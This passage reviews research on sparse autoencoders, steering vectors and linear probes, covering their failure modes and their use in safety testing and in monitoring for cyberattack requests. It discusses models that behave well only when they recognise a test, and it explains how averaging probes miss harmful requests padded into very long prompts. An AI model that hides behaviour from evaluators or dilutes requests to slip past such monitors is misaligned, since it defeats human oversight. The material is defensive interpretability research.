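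This definition would make it harder to support the hypothesis with results from other layers or models. The main mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only a network's last layer, so they don't apply to Anthropic's sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview, which reads an earlier layer. Probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and why they do is an open problem, according to Lee and colleagues. Under this definition, a developer who releases a new model would have to test the hypothesis again for each feature that a safety tool is meant to detect.

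## How sparse autoencoders go wrong when the assumption is false

A sparse autoencoder's penalty on active entries can be lower for a dictionary that lacks the network's own features than for one that contains them. For example, if two perpendicular features always appear together at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when each has its own entry and 1.41 when a single diagonal entry represents both. Training therefore merges the two features, even if a later layer of the network uses only one of them.

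Few features always appear together, but many overlap in more limited ways, which also causes errors. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and texts about dogs often mention barking.

### Absorption, splitting and hedging

Suppose a general feature appears in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. If each feature has its own entry, the average penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The autoencoder can lower it through what researchers call absorption, adding the general feature's direction to the specific entry and switching the general entry off whenever the specific feature is present. The average penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

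*A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a four-entry autoencoder on four artificial features, one that occurred 25% of the time and three that each occurred 5% of the time. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one.

*Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an entry for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another entry responds specifically to that name. A researcher who checked a sample of texts would probably still label the general entry "female names". An entry for deception could similarly fail to activate on some kinds of deception, perhaps lies about test results, and a reviewer who used that entry to search transcripts would miss those lies. Mencattini and colleagues describe a similar failure in images, where the entry for an object does not activate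 on patches in the object's interior.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether entries combine as concepts should. For example, calling a shovel yellow should activate entries for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" active. They added up to five adjectives to a noun in 200 test sequences and found that changes in the active entries poorly matched people's judgements of the change in meaning. Absorption could cause this mismatch, but it could also occur because the network itself does not represent a yellow shovel as "yellow" plus "shovel".

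In feature splitting, several narrow entries replace a general one, so that a dictionary has "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but no entry for punctuation. The usual loss can't prevent this because it is calculated separately for each input. If one entry covers 100 inputs at strength 1, or two entries with the same direction cover 50 each, the reconstruction and penalty for each input are the same. *C²R* (2026) proposes an extra penalty that takes the square root of each entry's summed squared strengths across inputs. This penalty is 10 for the single entry and 14.1 in total for the two. It should reduce splitting whenever a certain mathematical condition holds, and that condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 pairs of entries affected by absorption.

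Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, but minimizing reconstruction error can also distort features. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one entry, and half of the texts that mention a dog also mention barking. An entry that points along "dog" has an average squared error of 0.5 on these texts, because it doesn't capture the barking. Turning the entry 32 degrees towards "barking" lowers the error to 0.19, but the entry then also responds to barking when no dog is present.

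Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and found that it gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. It occurs only when features are correlated and the dictionary has fewer entries than there are features. They think dictionaries for language models almost certainly meet both conditions.

### Too few active entries

Developers also decide how many entries may be active on an average token, a setting called L0. They have usually treated it as a trade-off between a shorter description of each activation (lower L0) and a more accurate one (higher L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features that are really active.

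One experiment used five artificial features, of which two were active on average, with one positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five. Another autoencoder started at the correct answer but had L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away, and its entries for the four features each took on some of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, the entries took on a negative amount of the fifth instead. In a language model, an entry for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

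In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while training produced a dictionary that mixed features together but had an error of only 2.73. They prove that whenever L0 is too low, some small change to the correct dictionary reduces the error, so training moves away from it. Developers commonly compare dictionaries by accuracy at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to discard the correct one.

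Setting L0 too high does less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many entries were still correct, whereas at 5 all of them were affected. An autoencoder that started training at 20 and finished at 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 at which the directions of dictionary entries overlap least on average, which was the correct value in their artificial data. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, their estimate matched the L0 that gave the best results on probing tasks, and they conclude that most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0. The method may be less reliable if the network gives related features overlapping directions, as the networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* do. The L0 with the least overlap would then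 not necessarily be the one with the least mixing.

### Known features and random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether accurate reconstruction shows that an autoencoder has found the right features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them. They gave every autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

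The tests covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the strongest entries for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for activation, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
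| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7–9% |

When features varied in frequency, as they do in language, every design explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but almost all the features it recovered were among the most common. When frequencies were equal, the three weaker designs had explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost no features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

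They regard this as an easy test because the features were independent, but the features may have interfered with each other more than they would in a real model's activations. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be 0.26. Interference can't be the whole explanation, though, since TopK recovered nearly everything when the features were equally common.

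The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that had parts held at random values. If a standard measure detects learned features, the trained autoencoder should score much higher. They used four such measures: variance explained, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, one language model describes an entry and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing tests how well a single entry can classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

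The trained autoencoders explained 85% of the variance and scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.72 for causal editing. The versions with random parts reached 79%, 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. These figures come from different versions, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B show:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
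| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting values | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random values | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights, which determine what activates each entry, frozen at random values | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across several models and layers, the trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Training therefore helps, but these scores don't reliably measure how much.

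The version whose directions are kept near their random starting values can still partly match real features. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with a real feature, about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap to about 0.31. Sparse probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, so their conclusion holds up fairly well against this objection.

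The causal editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, a version of the JumpReLU autoencoder that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in sparse probing still scored 0.485 for causal editing, while the fully trained version scored only 0.527.

TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations, where its restricted versions also performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the restricted versions for comparison.

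### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a dictionary lists the features a network uses, training it again should produce roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs for dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on part of Llama 3 8B. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than older ReLU dictionaries, even at the same sparsity, so the design that did best on artificial data is not the most repeatable on real data.

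The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs up the entries of two dictionaries and counts a pair as the same feature if the cosine is above 0.7 for both the reading and the writing directions. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, but two entries 45 degrees apart could still respond to noticeably different texts.

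*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features which reappear between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. The 30% figure is therefore less worrying for someone who wants a summary of what a network is doing than for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because rare features are the most likely to change from run to run.

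Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern in this instability. In artificial data, different runs could recover the same plane or other small subspace but describe it with different dictionary entries. One run might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical entry, and another with two diagonal ones. This is a failure of identifiability, so more activations of the same kind would not show which pair is right. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

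### Benchmarks for choosing between dictionaries

Researchers use the SAEBench benchmarks to decide which sparse autoencoder designs are better. Chanin (2026) audited them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by measuring how much scores vary by chance, whether they improve during training, and whether they agree with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two benchmarks failed at their standard settings. Targeted probe perturbation removes the entries associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. Rerunning one version of this benchmark on the same autoencoder with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing entries can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when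 it should identify a profession. With the 500 most relevant entries removed, scores on both benchmarks fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

Similar designs were hard to tell apart even on the better benchmarks. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and could confidently tell the variants apart on only seven of 34 measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

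Four of the seven successful measures assess reconstruction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already shown that the wrong dictionary can score better on reconstruction when L0 is too low. Another of the seven, the score that combines both halves of causal editing, varies by only 0.2% between reruns, but the results with random parts show that this repeatability doesn't make it a valid measure of learned features. The most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

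### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders are useful for detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. This test avoids the question of true features. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and jailbreaks, then tested them on different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

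Classifiers based on a few dictionary entries coped poorly with unfamiliar prompts, although the researchers had expected them to cope well because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using a single entry could not even fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

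Part of the problem was that rebuilding the activations lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

It is unclear how much of the failure was due to the dictionary. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. They also suggest that "harmful intent", as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which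 isn't a claim about sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that a tool should help with tasks people care about, and that a gap this large suggested the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), that classifiers based on dictionary entries sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared when compared with a strong enough alternative.

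The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders because of several negative results, including the one from the harmful-intent experiment. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately built to deceive, and on reasoning models. The team kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others. Anthropic was still using a sparse autoencoder a year later to examine Claude Mythos Preview.

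### Circles, curves and patches

Some concepts may not be single directions at all. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. They found that weekdays form a loop, and that temperatures, years and colours also form smooth shapes, with similar values close together. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's also changed the model's answers gradually, so the shape affects behaviour. (A straight push in one direction can leave the curve, which matters for steering.)

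A sparse autoencoder could represent a circle with a few entries that span its plane, or with many entries that each respond to one stretch of it. The sparsity penalty can be lower with many entries. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle of radius one. With seven entries, one for each day, the penalty is 1 per token. Four entries, pointing in both directions along the plane's two axes, can also rebuild every day exactly, but the penalty averages 1.27 per token.

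Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix these solutions. Describing a shape well took many more entries than it has dimensions, and the entries overlapped. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A researcher who saw only one of these entries would have little reason to suspect it was part of a timeline. This could also explain why dictionaries are unstable, since a curve can be divided into patches in many equally good ways.

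However, a concept that forms a circle can still be a set of linear features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each word was a separate feature by construction, yet the twelve months formed a circle, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. A linear readout still recovered the individual months, explaining 98% of their variation. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

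The same paper describes circles and maps that don't come from features appearing together. A network trained to classify whether one American city lies north-west or south-east of another learned the cities' coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. Its accuracy was 98% with the full representation, 93% with only the part that encoded coordinates, and 22% without that part. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its members appear together. If it does, the features may be separate but correlated, and if it doesn't, the network is more likely to be computing with a position on the shape.

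A dictionary with one entry per month is correct if the network stores twelve correlated features, but it wrongly splits up a single object if the network stores a position in the year. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with Wednesday and Thursday probably can't settle which is true for weekdays, because moving between two separate features could also change the answers gradually.

In defence of sparse autoencoders, Bhalla and colleagues also argue that if the rebuilt activations are accurate, the dictionary must have preserved the shape, even if it has spread the shape over many entries. They recovered some of these shapes by grouping entries according to how often they are active together or exclude one another, and found an unexpected shape for uncertainty about scientific measurements. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions worked poorly, because patches of the same curve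 can point in quite different directions. They regard their grouping method as a workaround, and it also depends on the reconstruction being accurate enough for the purpose, which it was not for DeepMind's unfamiliar prompts.

Sparse autoencoders have held up best as a way to generate hypotheses. While preparing the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the entries best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this imbalance before training their classifiers, which probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar faults, so the advantage of sparse autoencoders may be convenience. Marks agrees with a view from the discussion of DeepMind's results, that sparse autoencoders are more like clustering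 algorithms than a way to find a model's true directions.

Absorbed or unstable dictionary entries do less harm when a researcher uses them as leads, because the researcher can check each lead against the text. They do more harm when a developer treats an inactive entry as evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone, because an inactive entry gives a reviewer nothing to check.

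## Steering a model along a straight line

A researcher who suspects that a direction in a network represents some concept can shift activations along it and observe how the model behaves. Researchers usually build these steering vectors with contrastive activation addition.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example in which the target behaviour is impatience. The researcher asks the model whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and runs it twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Both times they record the activation at the answer in one chosen layer. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one gives the difference for that question, and averaging the differences over a few hundred questions gives the steering vector s. When the model later answers new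 questions, the researcher replaces each activation a in that layer with

a + λs

where λ is the dose.

This procedure relies on a very literal reading of the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes that one direction captures the whole behaviour and that adding the same vector suits every input, whatever the original activation. It also assumes that the effect is proportional to λ, so halving λ halves the change.

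### How often the push goes the wrong way

Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set covered one trait, such as a willingness to manipulate people. Braun made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others by measuring how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the test questions, steering towards a behaviour made the matching answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. At 50%, the vector's intended direction doesn't help predict whether it will make the matching answer more or less likely on a particular question.

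Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is agreement, which Braun measures as the average cosine between each question's own difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their averages:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(mean of the two variances)

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 31% of each group falls on the wrong side of the halfway point when d′ is 1, and 2% when d′ is 4. Higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern from the same model and questions, so it is not independent confirmation.

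Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. A typical question's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical question's difference would then point about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

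Braun mostly used the same λ for every behaviour, so this shrinkage also gave behaviours with low agreement a smaller push, which would weaken the effect even if the direction were perfect. But a smaller push can't explain why so many questions moved the wrong way.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured how well the prediction held across six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total spread within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. For agreement, the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models. A developer could use either measure to screen out behaviours with little hope of being steered before trying to steer them, but would still misjudge a fair number.

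To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of each behaviour. Their best predictor had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the steering vector matched that direction. It was only weakly related to how many other features were active, and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that steering fails when averaging finds the wrong direction. But they gave every artificial behaviour one true direction, so the experiment can't distinguish a badly estimated direction from a behaviour that has no single direction.

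Braun favours the second explanation, partly because better training prompts didn't help. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. None was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others.

### Sorting the failures

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, examined failures on individual prompts with one-word answers, such as "The opposite of hot is". A clustering algorithm sorted the failed prompts into four types by features of their activations. The shares below are ranges across three groups of prompts.

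| Type of failure | Share of failures | Sign in the activations | Billa's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points against the steering vector | The model does not encode the concept for this prompt |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | None | The right word came second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Tiny random changes have large effects | The layer is unstable, so try a neighbouring one |
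| Low engagement | About 10% | Tiny changes have almost no effect, and the concept is faint | The model barely processes the prompt |

The clusters were only moderately distinct, and the most common type has more than one possible explanation. An activation that points against the vector may mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, as Billa proposes. It could also mean that the model encodes the concept along a different direction for that prompt, which would contradict the method's central assumption.

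The choice of layer matters too. Billa applied each model's final prediction step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and scored each layer by how often the right word was already the top prediction. Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's highest score in any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well it could be steered. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that score zero in every layer can hardly be steered. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the models and at least 0.84 on the other three.

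Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default. Billa tried this to push Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris, and it had no effect. Steering at layer 22 of 26 did work, and the model's output placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris. In a related experiment, trained linear classifiers identified concepts with over 93% accuracy in every layer, including those where steering had no effect. Detecting a concept in a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work there.

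The assumption that a steering vector's effect grows steadily with its strength is also an idealisation. Subtracting a refusal vector at half strength made a small Llama model comply with requests it had refused, but at four times that strength or more, its answers degenerated into repetition.

Steering can also change the intended property without removing the harm. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a model steered to counter gender stereotypes. Given "Boys are careless", the model dropped the reference to boys but kept the insult, answering that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

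### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a steering vector can reliably make a model more polite without being the model's representation of politeness, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

If an activation has three numbers and the later layers ignore the third, adding (1, 0, 0) and adding (1, 0, 5) produce exactly the same behaviour, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.2. In a real network, a small push λs changes the outputs by roughly λJs, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then s plus any multiple of n has the same effect as s. We therefore can't identify the real vector from the model's behaviour.

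The proof covers only pushes small enough for this approximation to hold. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors of length one to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for one model and 0.13 for the other, both negligible by convention. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the original vector, because the same addition would turn a vector of length one by 45 degrees but a vector of length ten by only 6.

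They also compared each steering vector with one found by a different method, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. In the most striking case, the two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This result fits the theory badly, because if perpendicular components do nothing, two vectors with a negative cosine should push sentiment in opposite directions. Most likely, neither vector changed sentiment much at the dose used.

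The vectors Braun derived from seven kinds of prompt are perhaps better evidence, because they did shift behaviour on average. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well overall. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, however, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types.

Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that a vector can shift outputs in the intended direction. They object only to treating that success as proof of what the vector represents. A developer who just wants politer answers can use any of the equivalent vectors.

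### Cutting across a curve

In some models' activations, the days of the week form a loop, so steering in a straight line from one day to another leaves the loop. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos 77°, or 0.22, from the centre, because its distance is the cosine of half the angle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the part of the activation that encodes the day therefore has only 22% of its normal length. The model never produces such an activation when it represents a particular day, so its later layers weren't trained to process it. Between neighbouring days, the midpoint keeps 90% of the length, and the problem almost disappears.

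Adding the same vector also has different effects at different points on the circle. The vector that takes Monday to Tuesday, added to Friday, moves it about four fifths of the way back to Thursday and off the circle. Curvature could therefore make some questions move the wrong way, as they do in Braun's data, although nobody has shown that it is the cause there.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer. They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the model's output probabilities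 were from those it produces without steering, so a lower total across the steps means more natural behaviour.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the curved path, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single answer. Moving halfway along the straight path therefore did not produce half the change. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so a researcher who replaces Monday with Thursday outright gets the same result either way.

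The damage can be harder to notice when the output still looks reasonable. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to imitate them. They then steered it from a distribution with a mean of 300 halfway towards one with a mean of 700, aiming to keep the standard deviation at 100. Steering along a straight line moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out, an error that checking only the mean would have missed. Steering along a curved path kept the spread closer to its target.

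Weekdays and numbers have a known order, so the curve is easy to draw. For traits like power-seeking, researchers have to estimate the shape from data. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) do this by fitting a polynomial surface to the activations. On artificial, strongly curved surfaces, their method ended up about a third as far from the data as straight steering did. They also report consistent improvements on several behaviours in two small language models. With a polynomial of degree one, the method reduces to a standard form of linear steering.

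Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, mapped about 2,000 personas in three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along the curved surface correctly predicted which of two personas would behave more like a third 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. The gain is real but modest, and it concerns prediction, not steering. When they steered between personas, the curved path gave more coherent results than the straight one mainly where the surface bent most, and the two methods are equivalent where the surface is flat.

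A straight line has the advantage of being hard to overfit. Braun points out that a more flexible method, which can fit many shapes, may fit the quirks of a small training set and then generalise badly.

### Steering in safety tests

Developers use steering in safety testing mainly to find out what a model would do if it believed something else. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being watched. Researchers can look for a direction that represents this recognition and steer the model against it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. If its behaviour changes little, they may conclude that recognition did not distort the results.

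That inference is risky. If a model behaves just as well after the push, either recognition had no influence on its behaviour or the push failed to suppress recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests but would do so in 8% if it didn't recognise them as tests. If the vector has no effect, the measured rate stays at 2%, which is falsely reassuring. If the vector works on two thirds of the prompts and leaves the rate at 2% on the rest, the measured rate is 6%, which is alarming but still below 8%.

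A large change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. Steering too strongly could make the model too incoherent to carry out a harmful plan, or could produce bad behaviour that it would never show without steering. Different vectors can also have the same effect, so a vector that changes the model's behaviour may represent something other than its recognition of tests, such as caution or formality.

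Developers can test for some of these problems. They can check whether steering makes the model mention less often that it is being tested, though the model might stop mentioning its suspicion and still act on it. They can also steer with random vectors of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A stronger check is to try the method on a model trained to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it. If a vector built the same way doesn't expose that model's misbehavior, then finding none in another model is only weak reassurance.

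It is uncertain how often steering fails in the largest models. The results from Braun and from Bhattarai and Alhanai come from multiple-choice questions put to models with at most 14 billion parameters, while safety tests often involve long tasks. Billa cites encouraging work on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts that causally affect behaviour. Recognition of tests may be as easy to steer as emotions, but the emotion results do not establish that, and Braun found that behaviours within a single model differed greatly in how well they could be steered.

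## Probes that read one direction in deployed systems

A probe reads activations without changing them, so it can't disrupt a model's behavior as steering can, and it relies on less of the linear representation hypothesis. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes as a research tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Their probes measured only how well weighted sums of a layer's activations could separate categories. Developers now use probes as alarms, which is more demanding because an alarm has to work on inputs its developers didn't have when they built it.

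The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people with good intentions ask similar questions, for example about how a famous breach happened. The simplest probe they tested takes the activation x of each of the prompt's n tokens, from a layer halfway through the model, and computes

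score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here w is the probe's list of learned weights, and w·x is the weighted sum for one token. The system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Treating the score as a sign of harmful intent involves three assumptions:

1. One direction, w, separates attacks from harmless requests.
2. The direction and the threshold mean the same in production as they did in training.
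3. Averaging over tokens keeps the signal.

### How averaging hides an attack

Suppose every token of a harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the system flags a prompt when its average score is above a threshold of 0. Fifty harmful tokens among fifty harmless ones average +1.5, so the system flags the prompt. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same fifty give an average of about −1, nearly the same as a harmless prompt, although the highest token score is still +4. Adding the fifty harmful tokens to just 200 harmless ones is enough to bring the average down to the threshold.

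Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 mostly short examples and deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. For instance, the harmless test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. The researchers also tested the probes on long prompts, which they made by surrounding short requests with public code until the prompts nearly filled Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Prompts this long are common when people paste in a whole codebase, but the training data and the data used to set thresholds contained no long prompts.

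The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues also calculated a weighted error for each classifier, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The averaging probe's weighted error was 6.2%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the probe missed nearly every long attack.

### Replacing the average and the single direction

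One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average. This drops the third assumption but adds a new one, that harmless tokens never score highly by chance. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. One of the maximum-score designs flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

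A rolling window is a compromise in which the probe averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. A stray +4 among nine tokens at −1 averages −0.5, which raises no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +4, average +4. The signal is averaged over only ten tokens, however long the prompt is.

A third change is to pass each activation through a small nonlinear network, which removes the assumption of a single direction. Suppose phishing requests lie at x = +2 along some line, malware requests at x = −2 and harmless requests at x = 0. No weighted sum with one threshold can separate both kinds of attack from the harmless requests. A network can separate them by computing ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), which is 1 for either attack and 0 for a harmless request.

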